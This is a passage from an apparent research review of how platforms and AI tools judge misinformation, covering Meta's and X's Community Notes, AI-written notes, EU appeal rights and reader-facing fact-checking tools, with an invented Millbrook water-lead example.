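Most of this evidence comes from short online surveys in which participants had to respond to every headline. In the study by He and colleagues, which took participants about 20 minutes, they also had to have at least one exchange with the chatbot per headline. Somebody scrolling through a feed might ignore the check, or might see hundreds of verdicts over several months and learn when to doubt them.

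Researchers also choose the headlines, and about half of those in the two main experiments on belief were false. False posts are probably much rarer on a platform, so a larger share of a checker's "false" verdicts would be wrong. Readers who trusted the checker could doubt more true posts than false ones, although they would also see many more true posts confirmed.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined the results of many earlier experiments and found that people were more sceptical of headlines shown with pictures than of headlines alone. Their discernment, or ability to tell true headlines from false ones, did not differ significantly between the formats. Comparing discernment across studies is therefore safer than comparing how many people believed a headline.

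The results also depend on the model and on what people expect of AI. Findings about ChatGPT 3.5 from March 2023 are weak evidence of how a leading model of late 2026 would affect discernment, and opinions about "algorithms" from 2022 may not apply to chatbots that people now use regularly.

These experiments don't show whether a wrong verdict does more damage when it comes from an AI or from a human expert. Moon and Kahlor varied who was credited with the fact-checks but used only correct ones, while all the wrong verdicts in He and colleagues' experiments came from AI. Researchers could test this by randomly crediting each verdict in a set of right and wrong ones to an AI or a human fact-checker.

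## Who makes the final call on large platforms?

The company that runs a platform usually makes the final call. Fact-checkers or volunteers may supply the verdict, but the company writes the rules on what happens next and can change them. Community Notes on X comes closest to an exception, because human raters decide which corrections readers see. By June 2026, though, software was writing more than half of the notes that raters approved.

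### Who chooses, who judges and who acts

The main arrangements divide the work like this:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the claim | Who gives the verdict | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal or demotion | Software | Software, sometimes with staff review | The platform, through its rules and thresholds |
| Expert ratings | Fact-checkers, often from posts the platform suggests | Fact-checkers | The platform |
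| Volunteer notes | Users and, increasingly, software | Volunteers who rate proposed notes | Readers, since the post stays up |
| Chatbot on request | The user who asks | The chatbot | The user |
| AI-assisted fact-checking | A fact-checker, from software's suggestions | The fact-checker and editors | Whoever reads the article or made the claim |

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, still removes some falsehoods itself. *Community Notes*, a Meta help page updated in September 2026, says the company removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. Both machine learning and review teams enforce its rules, but the page doesn't specify how often software acts alone. A false assurance that a school's water contains no lead might qualify for removal, but Meta would first have to know it was false.

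For less dangerous falsehoods, Meta has relied on expert fact-checkers at partner organisations to research and rate posts. When they rate a post False, Meta adds a warning label and shows the post to fewer people. Derechos Digitales' *Comentarios a Consejo Asesor de Contenido de Meta sobre notas comunitarias* (2025), a submission from a Latin American digital rights group, points out that the fact-checkers never removed posts or punished accounts. A publisher who lost readers because of a rating could dispute it with the fact-checker, but only Meta was responsible for the penalty.

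Governments can also influence what gets checked. In *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the two companies agreed under EU pressure to fact-check misinformation about Spain's border at Ceuta, where nearly 100 people had died in a July surge.

A chatbot such as Grok gives a verdict on whatever a user asks about, and about half of its true-or-false verdicts were "true". The verdict has no direct effect on the post, but X counts replies like "@grok is this true?" as a sign that a post may need a community note.

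At Full Fact, people decide whether a claim is false. The organisation's software finds new claims and looks for repeats of claims that staff have already checked. To find repeats, it converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and compares the lists. This method alone often confused different people or places, so Full Fact added a component that recognises names and trained another model to estimate how likely a match is. Staff used the resulting alerts when a number of MPs were repeating the same misleading claim about migrant numbers. By February 2025, more than 40 organisations in 30 countries were using the tools every day.

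Matching reuses a verdict that a person has already reached, so the main danger is attaching a sound verdict to the wrong claim. Lee and colleagues' software made this mistake when it paired claims that gave different numbers of deaths in the Capitol riot. At Full Fact, such an error wastes a few minutes, because a person reads the alert before contacting anyone. The same error would mislead readers on a platform that automatically put warning labels on every match.

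### Meta's move from fact-checkers to volunteers

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it was replacing its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes. Volunteers write notes of up to 500 characters with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate them. Meta publishes a note only when people who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

Meta promises that a note won't affect who can see a post or how widely people can share it. The post's author can ask for a review by different contributors, but the note stays up in the meantime. Meta used to show a post to fewer people if fact-checkers rated it False, whereas a post with a note loses only the readers whom the note puts off. The loss of that penalty may matter just as much as the replacement of experts with volunteers, which most of the debate has been about.

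Meta says 1.4 million contributors have produced more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people in the US saw one in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor. Most notes people write never appear, because they don't win agreement from people with different viewpoints. In 2025 Meta put the published share at 6%, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. The share on X is around 10%.

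These totals don't show whether notes reach the falsehoods that matter most. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on only 3.0% of those on Instagram, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that on a given day it puts notes on twice as many posts as it labelled under the old US programme, and that its system is newer than X's. Both sides may be right, since volunteers can write more corrections than professionals did while choosing different posts. AFP's choices aren't a perfect standard of importance, but the posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud.

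Outside the United States, Meta's fact-checking programme was still running in late 2026. On September 9, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Readers can't see the notes during the test, and fact-checking continues unchanged, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026). Meta intends to publish notes and move away from fact-checkers in these countries once it is confident the system works. It has given no date and has announced no changes for other countries. Meta reportedly renewed fact-checkers' contracts outside the US for 2026, but with less money.

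The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, had already advised caution in March 2026. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* recommended leaving out countries with a history of organised disinformation networks, countries in crisis or protracted conflict, and, until Meta could show that it protects contributors' privacy, repressive countries with weak civil societies. The International Fact-Checking Network says the test ignores this advice because it includes Nicaragua, Venezuela, El Salvador and Ecuador. The network's members stand to lose income if the programme ends, but the danger to volunteers is real. A Nicaraguan who writes a note correcting the government takes a much greater risk than an American who does so.

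After the test began, the Oversight Board asked Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on fact-checks (*Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, The Straits Times, 2026). The report came from AFP, one of Meta's partners. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) found that notes on X cited fact-checking sources up to five times as often as earlier work had reported. If Meta's funding for fact-checkers ended, volunteers would have fewer fact-checks to cite.

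### How X decides which notes to show

X, then called Twitter, started its system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then tries to explain all the ratings with one equation:

> predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who rate most notes generously. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that the software infers from who tends to agree with whom, without asking about politics. In practice, they line up closely with left and right. The software picks the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings. The note term is the part of a note's popularity that generous raters and shared viewpoints don't explain, and X shows the note only if this term is above a threshold.

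Suppose two people propose notes on the sober post about Millbrook. The first note links to the laboratory's report, which records the lead. The second accuses the county's ruling party of lying. In this invented example, each rater has a viewpoint of either −1 or +1, the overall mean is 0.3, every rater term is 0 and the threshold is 0.4.

| | Note linking to the report | Note accusing the party |
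|---|---|---|
| Average rating from raters at −1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average rating from raters at +1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Note term | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Result | Shown | Not shown |

For the accusing note, the equation gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 for raters at +1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1 for those at −1, which matches their ratings. If 900 of every 1,000 raters were at +1, that note would have the higher simple average, 0.82 against 0.79, and would win an ordinary vote. Its note term would still be 0.2, so one side can't get a note shown just by outnumbering the other.

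The same rule can hide accurate notes. If the lead became a party issue and the ratings for the laboratory note changed to 0.3 and 0.9, its note term would fall to 0.3 and X wouldn't show it, even though the report hadn't changed. The rule would also let through a wrong note that both sides find plausible. Angie Holan, who now directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told Mantzarlis that she worries polarising claims will go without notes on Meta's platforms, which use a similar rule. The Oversight Board adds that a single measure of disagreement may work badly in some countries. Where language, religion and caste also divide people, majority groups could agree on a note that harms a minority.

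A note also effectively needs at least ten ratings to be shown, because the algorithm pulls the note term towards zero when ratings are few. More than half of the notes without a result have fewer than ten. A note about one school's water might never get that many.

One study, by Slaughter and colleagues, found that reposts fell by 46% after X showed a note on a post. A note can therefore greatly reduce a post's audience even though the platform imposes no penalty.

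### When software writes the notes

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers run software that proposes notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the rules. A new AI writer first has to pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes, covering working links, abusive language and whether the notes address the claim without adding opinion. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate:

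> hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Raters can see that software wrote a note, and they rate it through the same process as human notes.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested this on X itself. From November 2025 to January 2026, their AI note writer used Grok-4-fast to gather evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. It skipped 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% because it had too little evidence. The researchers compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same set of posts.

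| | LLM notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached "helpful", full sample | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Reached "not helpful", full sample | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average helpfulness score, same raters | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Reached "helpful", same raters | 2.40% | 1.89% |

People had a head start, which may partly explain their apparent advantage in the first row. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

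To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The LLM notes then scored significantly higher. They also reached "helpful" slightly more often, but that difference was not statistically significant. Few notes of either kind reached "helpful" because this method discards most of the ratings. The results suggest that raters liked the LLM notes at least as much as the human ones, and that the 13% and 18% reflect timing as well as quality.

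The researchers also report that LLM notes got better ratings across the political spectrum, but in their own model the advantage was about 0.10 points on the 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. This gap matters because the system requires agreement from both sides. Raters more often credited the LLM notes with good sources, but also more often marked them as unnecessary, typically because the LLM had treated a joke or an opinion as a literal claim.

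By summer 2026, the biggest AI writer of Community Notes on X was the company's own "Community Writer". SpaceXAI built it, and Miller and his five co-authors all work on Community Notes there, so they were evaluating their own product. In June 2026, Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved, while using only 22% of the ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time.

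Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with an 86.0% increase in the number of notes shown each day between September 2025 and September 2026. They compare averages before and after, with no control group, so the increase may partly reflect other changes on X during that year. Their figures also suggest that the number of human notes shown fell, although they describe AI writing as an addition to human writing. For every 100 notes shown before the change, 186 were shown a year later. If the Community Writer's share was still 52%, it supplied about 97 of them, and everyone else, including other AI writers, supplied about 89. Human writers would then have produced at least 11% fewer shown notes than before. They may have left posts to the software or lost interest.

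### Drafts that people can correct

In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and contributors rate it and can suggest changes. Grok then decides whether to produce a new version and which suggestions to use. Contributors rate each new version, and X shows a version only if its ratings qualify it as "helpful".

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May 5, 2026, for 10,600 posts. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to sort people's suggestions by type and Grok 4.20 to judge whether each one had made it into the next version. About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note at all. Criticism of sources was rarer but made it into the next version more often, 37.7% of the time.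 Grok used only 1.2% of the suggestions based on moral or personal values, and 4% of those that objected to AI writing notes.

Feedback seems to help. The final versions scored significantly higher than the first drafts, and notes that went through more versions improved more. The best versions also scored higher than the first drafts, but picking the best of several would produce that result even if the revisions were random. Suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints led to smaller improvements.

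However, very few of these notes reach readers. Raters judged 1.8% of them "helpful", compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. A shortage of raters is a likely cause, since the median collaborative note had five, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. Only 40.9% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second. The posts may also be harder cases, as 76.5% had no other proposed note.

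People did better than software in Li and Bakker's full sample but worse in De and colleagues' sample. Much of this difference comes from how the samples were chosen. Li and Bakker's human notes were all on posts that users had flagged and the software had then written a note on. De and colleagues counted human notes on any post, including obscure ones that few people would rate. Neither pair of percentages is a general measure of whether people or software write better notes.

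### Do the raters still decide?

On X, human raters formally make the final call. An AI note appears only if raters with different viewpoints support it, and most of the time they don't. In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer proposed notes on about 39,000 posts, and X showed its notes on roughly 3,600 of them, or one in eleven.

But raters can choose only among the notes that somebody proposes, and software now controls much of that supply. On the largest feed of posts open to AI writers, one model predicts how likely each post is to end up with an approved note, and discards about 83% of the feed before any drafting starts. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. Another can delete a note after only three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. These steps save volunteers' time, but they also mean that software often acts on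 a forecast of what raters will decide.

Of the posts with an approved note, 42% had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. That may be true of many posts, but on others perhaps nobody knew enough to write an alternative, and approving a draft takes far less knowledge than writing one. A rater who has never heard of Millbrook can see that a note is polite and has a link, but would have to open the laboratory's report to find out whether the note is right.

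X's developers trained one of the Community Writer's models, a version of Grok, on notes that people had rated helpful. The model should learn to be accurate if raters reward accuracy, but if they also reward a neutral tone and familiar sources, it can learn those as shortcuts, much as detectors learn a news agency's house style. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but those notes predate AI writers. An audit in which people outside the company open and check the sources of approved AI notes would show whether raters' approval is still as reliable a sign of accuracy.

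Raters have therefore kept a veto, but software now selects much of what they vote on. The veto is useful, but it would be more useful if the same company's models did not also answer users' questions, draft the collaborative notes and select which human corrections to accept, because a single error in Grok could affect all three.

### Professionals, volunteers or both?

*Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies from 2022 to 2025 and compares the two approaches on trust, scalability (how many posts a system can handle and how many people it reaches) and impact (changes in what people believe or share). Volunteers did better on scalability and professionals on trust, while both had a moderate impact. One study that compared them directly found no significant difference in how much they reduced misinformation,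 although volunteers covered far more posts.

The likely reason is that many volunteer notes never appear, and others appear after most people have seen the post. Brandtzaeg and colleagues therefore want platforms to publish how many users see corrections and whether those users then share less misinformation.

The evidence is limited because only five of the 21 studies examined both approaches. The rest covered one or the other, so much of the ranking comes from comparing separate studies. Thirteen studies concerned X's system and eleven were from North America, so they are a weak guide to Nicaragua or El Salvador. The professionals' advantage in trust is also modest, since the review describes trust in both approaches as moderate.

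Brandtzaeg and colleagues recommend hybrids in which volunteers find and annotate posts while professionals review those that spread widely or could do serious harm. This seems sensible because it uses scarce experts where mistakes do the most harm, but the recommendation is based more on the strengths of the separate systems than on trials of a combined one. Fact-checkers have proposed a practical version to the Oversight Board. Their "fast lane" would approve certified fact-checkers' notes automatically or give their ratings extra weight. This would let accurate notes on divisive claims appear even when one side opposes them. It would also drop the requirement that both sides agree, which is the main reason a sceptic of fact-checkers might trust the notes.

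### The right to reasons and to a human review

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, to give the person affected a clear and specific statement of reasons. This applies whether the platform considers the content illegal or just against its own rules. The statement must set out the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automated means in detecting the post or making the decision, and explain how to challenge the result.

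Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, through the platform's own system. The platform must have qualified staff supervise its decisions on these complaints, and may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20. A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified outside body, although its decision does not bind the platform.

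The Act does not require a person to make the first decision. If software deleted the sensational post about Millbrook, the parent who wrote it would be entitled to an explanation and could then file a complaint, which staff would help decide. Other parents could miss the warning in the meantime.

These rights also apply only when the platform restricts something. They probably don't cover a note that leaves a post's reach unchanged, or a chatbot's reply that calls a true post false, even if readers stop believing the author. If Meta replaced expert ratings with notes in Europe, it would reduce the reach of fewer posts, but fewer authors would have a legal right to a reason. Meta's offer of a review by other contributors would then be a company policy that it could withdraw.

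Regulators do enforce the Act. According to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026), Meta settled one case in November 2026 by agreeing to let EU users report illegal content in two clicks. That case was about reporting illegal content, though, and most misinformation is legal.

### Should software have the authority?

Scale is the best argument for letting software decide. In June 2026, the largest feed of possibly misleading posts on X contained 24,389 posts a day. Five days of that feed contain more posts than all the fact-checks that Altuncu and colleagues collected, which span three decades. People will never carefully judge most of those posts, so the realistic alternative to an automatic decision is often no decision.

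Supporters can also point to consistency. A platform can apply one threshold to every post, whereas two fact-checking organisations give the same claim different ratings about a third of the time. But software isn't perfectly consistent either, since a model can give different verdicts on the same request. Consistency also makes a bad rule worse, because a detector that misreads a dialect makes the same mistake about everyone who writes in it, whereas a fact-checker's mistake affects one article.

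The case against letting automated systems make the final call rests largely on accountability. A fact-checking organisation that signs the International Fact-Checking Network's code has to publish its sources and correct its errors openly. When a detector removes a post, the people responsible are those who chose the training labels, the threshold and the penalty, and the post's author can rarely find out who they were. Publishing the system helps, and outside researchers could measure X's AI note writers because X releases its notes, ratings and scoring algorithm. Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to release similar data, but as of March 2026 the board had received only summary figures, in confidence.

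Appeals are supposed to catch the remaining mistakes, but they bring back the human work that automation was meant to save. The invented detector wrongly flags 120 true posts in every 1,000 posts it checks, so on a platform with a million posts a day, it would wrongly flag 120,000 a day. If one in ten of the people who wrote those posts complained and each complaint took ten minutes to review, the platform would need 250 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Even if the reviewers decided every case correctly, the other 108,000 posts would stay flagged because nobody had complained about them.

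## Which designs leave the judgement with the reader, and do they work?

Some tools leave a post unchanged and give the reader something to judge it with, such as a list of warning signs, the evidence or a note that the tool is uncertain. Readers use evidence most when they can open it without leaving the page, while explanations seem to make little difference. Most of these tools still give a verdict, and readers tend to shift their judgement towards whatever verdict they see. Researchers have rarely tested whether people who use such a tool get better at telling true posts from false ones.

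### Showing indicators without a verdict

TrustyTweet, a Firefox plugin for Twitter (now X), checks tweets for six indicators of misinformation but doesn't label any tweet false. The indicators are continuous capitals, excessive punctuation, wrong punctuation at the end of a sentence ("!!1"), too many emoticons, a default profile picture and a missing verification badge, especially on a celebrity's account. A box beside the tweet lists the ones it finds. Moving the mouse over an item highlights the part of the tweet that triggered it. Readers can also switch off any indicator they don't want.

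In *Countering Fake News Technically*, Hartwig and Reuter (2023) explain why their plugin shows indicators and leaves the judgement to the reader. They wanted to avoid reactance, the defiance people feel when a warning seems to push them. They also hoped that readers would learn the indicators and eventually stop needing the plugin. They gave up some accuracy for this, since they accept that opaque detectors find fake news much more reliably.

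Hartwig and Reuter tested the plugin with 27 people, who thought aloud while using it. Most found it helpful and intuitive, and the highlighting was among the features they valued most. Hartwig and Reuter concluded that the plugin must keep false alarms rare, because people who see too many will ignore or uninstall it before they have learned anything. Sessions like these can reveal usability problems, but they can't show whether the plugin helped anyone judge tweets more accurately.

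Leaving out the word "false" makes the warning less insulting, but TrustyTweet would still direct suspicion at the wrong Millbrook post, because only the sensational one has capitals and exclamation marks for the plugin to list. The learning effect could make this worse, because readers who had learned these indicators would apply them to posts the plugin never checked.

*From TikTok to Telegram* (Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of help on 1,004 people, using TikTok videos, Telegram voice messages and posts on X. Indicators and professional fact-checks both made people rate false posts as significantly less accurate, but none of the five kinds of help significantly reduced people's intention to share them.

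The improvement in accuracy ratings also disappeared when the help contained errors, such as a warning on an accurate post. Readers may have noticed the errors and stopped relying on the help, or kept relying on it and lost the benefit to the errors. Both explanations count against indicators based on wording, which are often wrong.

### Showing the evidence

A tool can instead show readers the documents behind a verdict. Links alone don't achieve much, since only 10% to 28% of people clicked them in earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues. In their January 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-14B, they put two evidence documents in the same window as each claim. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

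Participants also saw one of two kinds of explanation, or none. A verdict explanation gave reasons for the model's answer, and an uncertainty explanation described which passages raised or lowered the model's certainty.

| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
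| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |

The difference in opening evidence is statistically significant, but the differences in the last two rows are not. People with an explanation read less of the evidence and did about as well, so the explanation may have been an adequate summary for some claims. But a reader who stops at the explanation cannot tell when it misrepresents the documents.

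Every participant could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved their decisions. Participants were paid and had up to five minutes per claim, far longer than most people spend on a post. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of credibility instead, which could lead them to trust a false report that contains plenty of figures.

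The pilot sessions, in which the researchers first asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit, may be more revealing. People often concentrated on the documents and ignored the model's verdict. Partly to draw attention back to the model, the researchers then changed the question to whether to use the verdict and added a time limit. The abandoned version looks promising for a tool meant to leave the judgement with the reader, because the software finds the documents and the reader decides, but only three people tried it.

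### Do explanations make warnings more effective?

Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, asked 1,473 Americans to rate from 1 to 6 how likely they were to share 20 headlines, half of which were false. One group saw no warnings. A second group saw every false headline with a warning credited to a system that combined AI with ratings from ordinary people. A third group saw the same warnings with an explanation of how the system worked.

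| | Extra willingness to share true headlines over false ones |
|---|---|
| No warning labels | 0.27 points |
| Warning labels | 0.40 points |
| Warning labels with an explanation | 0.48 points |

Labels improved discernment both with and without an explanation, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Epstein and colleagues describe the explanation as roughly doubling the labels' effect, although their estimates (0.135 points without it and 0.217 with it) give an increase of about 60%. People who saw the explanation trusted the labels no more than people who didn't.

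The explanation was also the same under every headline. It described the system but gave no reason why each headline was false, so it could not help anybody check the claim.

The larger limitation is that the system was imaginary and its labels were always correct, so anyone who followed them more closely automatically showed better discernment, as the researchers acknowledge. They also cite earlier work in which nonsensical explanations, and explanations of wrong predictions, made people more likely to accept a computer's recommendation. The extra 0.08 points, if real, could therefore reflect either better understanding or more willingness to follow the labels.

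The experiment by Warren and colleagues is a better test in this respect because half of the verdicts were wrong. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people relied on the verdicts. The other study measured sharing rather than use of a verdict, but neither study gives much reason to expect a large benefit from explanations alone.

A conversation with an AI is a longer kind of explanation, and its benefits may not last. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) prompted an AI to persuade people of the correct answer about a headline and its picture. People believed the misinformation less afterwards but gained no lasting skill at spotting it. This gives some reason to doubt that readers will learn enough from a tool to stop needing it, although a persuasive conversation teaches something different from a list of indicators.

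### Checking only on request

Some tools check a claim only when the reader asks, so readers choose what to check and get no unwanted warnings. But a reader has to be suspicious first. Few parents would think of checking the sober Millbrook post, because nothing about it looks wrong.

Aletheia, Sallami and Aïmeur's browser extension that contains FakeCheckRAG, checks a claim only when the reader enters it in a box. It then returns a verdict and explains it in a separate panel. Users can also post disputed claims, comment and vote in a discussion hub, and a feed shows recent fact-checks collected through a Google service. The hub and the feed give readers more to judge a claim by than the verdict alone, but readers still get the verdict first.

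Sallami and Aïmeur showed 250 people a video about the extension and asked them to rate its features from 1 to 5. Claim checking averaged 4.00, the feed 3.99 and the hub 3.98, and the extension scored 83.4 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. These are good ratings, and the study was larger than usual for the field. Of the eleven earlier extensions they list, only two had a user study, with 27 and 16 participants.

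The ratings measure approval. Participants didn't have to decide whether any headline was true, so the study doesn't show whether Aletheia helps people tell true headlines from false ones. Three very different features received almost identical scores, which suggests that people were rating the general idea rather than each feature. The highest-rated statement, at 4.10, was that the explanations help people understand why something was flagged. But a clear explanation can still misrepresent the evidence, and the ratings don't show whether these did.

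A team co-led by the political scientist Jean-François Godbout built Veracity in Montreal, and it has been open to the public since August 2026. According to *Transparent AI to verify information* (2026), an announcement from IVADO, the research consortium behind Veracity, it first draws on what its model learned in training, then consults outside sources and gives more weight to those with higher credibility ratings. It shows a score from 0% to 100%, an explanation and the list of sources. The Canadian Senate added it to its staff's resources in May 2026.

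Veracity's makers present its result as an assessment to examine, not a final verdict. But a score of 10% beside a claim is a verdict in the ordinary sense, and a busy senator may well treat it as one. The list of sources is more convincing, because it lets a reader see when a low score came from, say, a single forum post.

IVADO acknowledges its tool's limits. The credibility ratings are fixed and come from earlier research. Reddit appeared among the sources in one demonstration, and Wikipedia topped the list of most credible sources in a French one. The same test in English found sources that the French version had missed. Submitting the same claim twice can produce slightly different results, and the model is Meta's Llama 3.3, which is old for late 2026.

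Fixed ratings have the same weakness as source-level labels, since an accurate report on a little-known website counts for less than a mistaken one in a large newspaper. IVADO gives no figures for Veracity's accuracy or its effect on readers.

### Abstaining and admitting uncertainty

A tool with too little evidence can decline to give a verdict. This avoids some mistakes, but common ways of scoring accuracy lower its score for doing so. When DeVerna and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5 in March 2023, it gave a verdict on 25 of 40 headlines and was right about 21 of those 25, or 84%. Berger and colleagues reused the data and, like the original researchers, counted every "unsure" as a mistake, which makes the accuracy 52%. A developer can raise the lower figure by making the model guess.

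A better report gives both a tool's accuracy on the claims it answered and the share of claims it answered. Those two numbers still don't show which claims it left unanswered. ChatGPT 3.5 gave "unsure" responses mostly to true headlines, so people who wanted to confirm a true story usually got no verdict.

Aletheia abstains less often than its design suggests. If GPT-4's confidence is still below 50 after three rounds of searching, the extension returns the last round's verdict, which can be "fake". A stricter rule would return "not enough information" in these cases.

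The wording of an abstention also matters. Veracity avoids calling anything "completely false". Instead, it reports that it could not verify the information, that the available sources are unreliable or that the claim is probably inaccurate. Godbout wants to encourage people to check for themselves, but readers need to know whether evidence is missing or contradicts the claim. Softer wording may also be less effective. Hartwig and Reuter cite research by Clayton and colleagues in which "rated false" warnings were significantly more effective than "disputed" ones.

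A more helpful message might specify what is missing, so that a parent would know whom to phone. For the sober post, it could read: "The only source found is the school's newsletter. No laboratory report was available."

Percentages can also express doubt, but they are easy to misread. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, one claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy needed to build it. The display read "False" with 31% certainty. A reader could reasonably take this to mean the claim was probably true, but the number came from entropy, which measures how evenly the model divided its probability between "True" and "False". The written explanations of uncertainty didn't always help, and one participant called some of them "very contradictory and confused".

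### An AI trained on the reader's own judgements

If people disagree about who should judge, each reader could train a personal detector. In *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023) built an AI that learned from which tweets a person had rated accurate or inaccurate, then predicted how that person would rate other tweets.

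The researchers analysed ratings from 50 people, each of whom judged three feeds of 26 tweets about COVID-19. Ratings of the first feed were used to train two identical copies of the AI. One copy's predictions for the second feed were hidden, while the other copy's predictions for the third feed appeared beside the tweets. People agreed with 65.6% of the hidden predictions and 74.7% of the visible ones, a difference of about two tweets per feed.

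This is striking because the AI was only predicting what the person already thought, not giving an expert opinion, and the participants' task was to correct it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found that the gap grew as people rated more tweets, which they interpret as increasing reliance. Part of the growth may come from a feedback loop. When someone follows a prediction, their rating becomes training data, and the AI's predictions and the person's ratings become more alike.

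The visible predictions always came last, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the difference. The study also measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people's judgements got worse.

Aïmeur and colleagues object to personalised verdicts on principle. They argue that a false claim about vaccines is false for everyone, whereas a shop can recommend vanilla to one customer and chocolate to another. Six of the participants objected on similar grounds, saying that there is one objective truth or that experts should do the assessing, and three worried about echo chambers. Participants rated the likely usefulness of such a tool at 2.69 out of 5 on average, although 25 liked the idea of a first filter for obvious falsehoods.

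Jahanbakhsh and colleagues can reply that their AI predicts an opinion and hides nothing from the reader's feed. It could also learn from people the reader trusts, such as a doctor or a fact-checker. This is a fair answer to the objection if the screen shows "you would probably doubt this", but not if it shows "inaccurate", because readers will then see their own opinion presented as fact.

Personalising other parts of a tool seems harmless. TrustyTweet lets users choose which indicators to see, and users could also choose the language or the amount of detail. There may be little need to tailor verdicts to people's politics. He and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 chatbots in July 2026 and found that correct verdicts worked for both liberals and conservatives.

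### Asking for the reader's view first

A tool can ask readers what they think before it shows them anything. Warren and colleagues describe this as a form of "cognitive forcing", in which people have to commit to an answer that they can then compare with the AI's. However, asking first may not be enough. Participants in the study by He and colleagues rated every headline before they questioned a chatbot, and they still moved about one point towards its wrong verdicts on true headlines. The study had no group that skipped the first rating, so it is unclear whether that rating reduced the shift.

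Asking readers to explain their ratings looks more promising. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' study, participants had to explain at least three of their ratings in each feed. On the tweets they explained, they agreed with the visible predictions no more often than people had agreed with the hidden ones. But participants chose which tweets to explain, and they tended to pick those they felt sure about, where a prediction would have had less influence. Choosing the tweets at random would be a better test.

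Berger and colleagues propose collecting the person's judgement and the AI's separately and then combining them, instead of showing the person the AI's advice. They report that this improves accuracy. However, the rule for combining the two judgements determines the final verdict, so the method may suit a newsroom better than a reader who wants to make up their own mind.

All of these methods take effort from the reader. Someone scrolling through hundreds of posts will not write a reason for each one, so Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest asking only occasionally. People who know a question might appear may also pay more attention to the posts without one, but this is untested.

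### Letting readers dispute a result

Readers sometimes know more than the software. A parent with the laboratory's report could correct a wrong verdict on the sober post within minutes if the tool let readers submit corrections.

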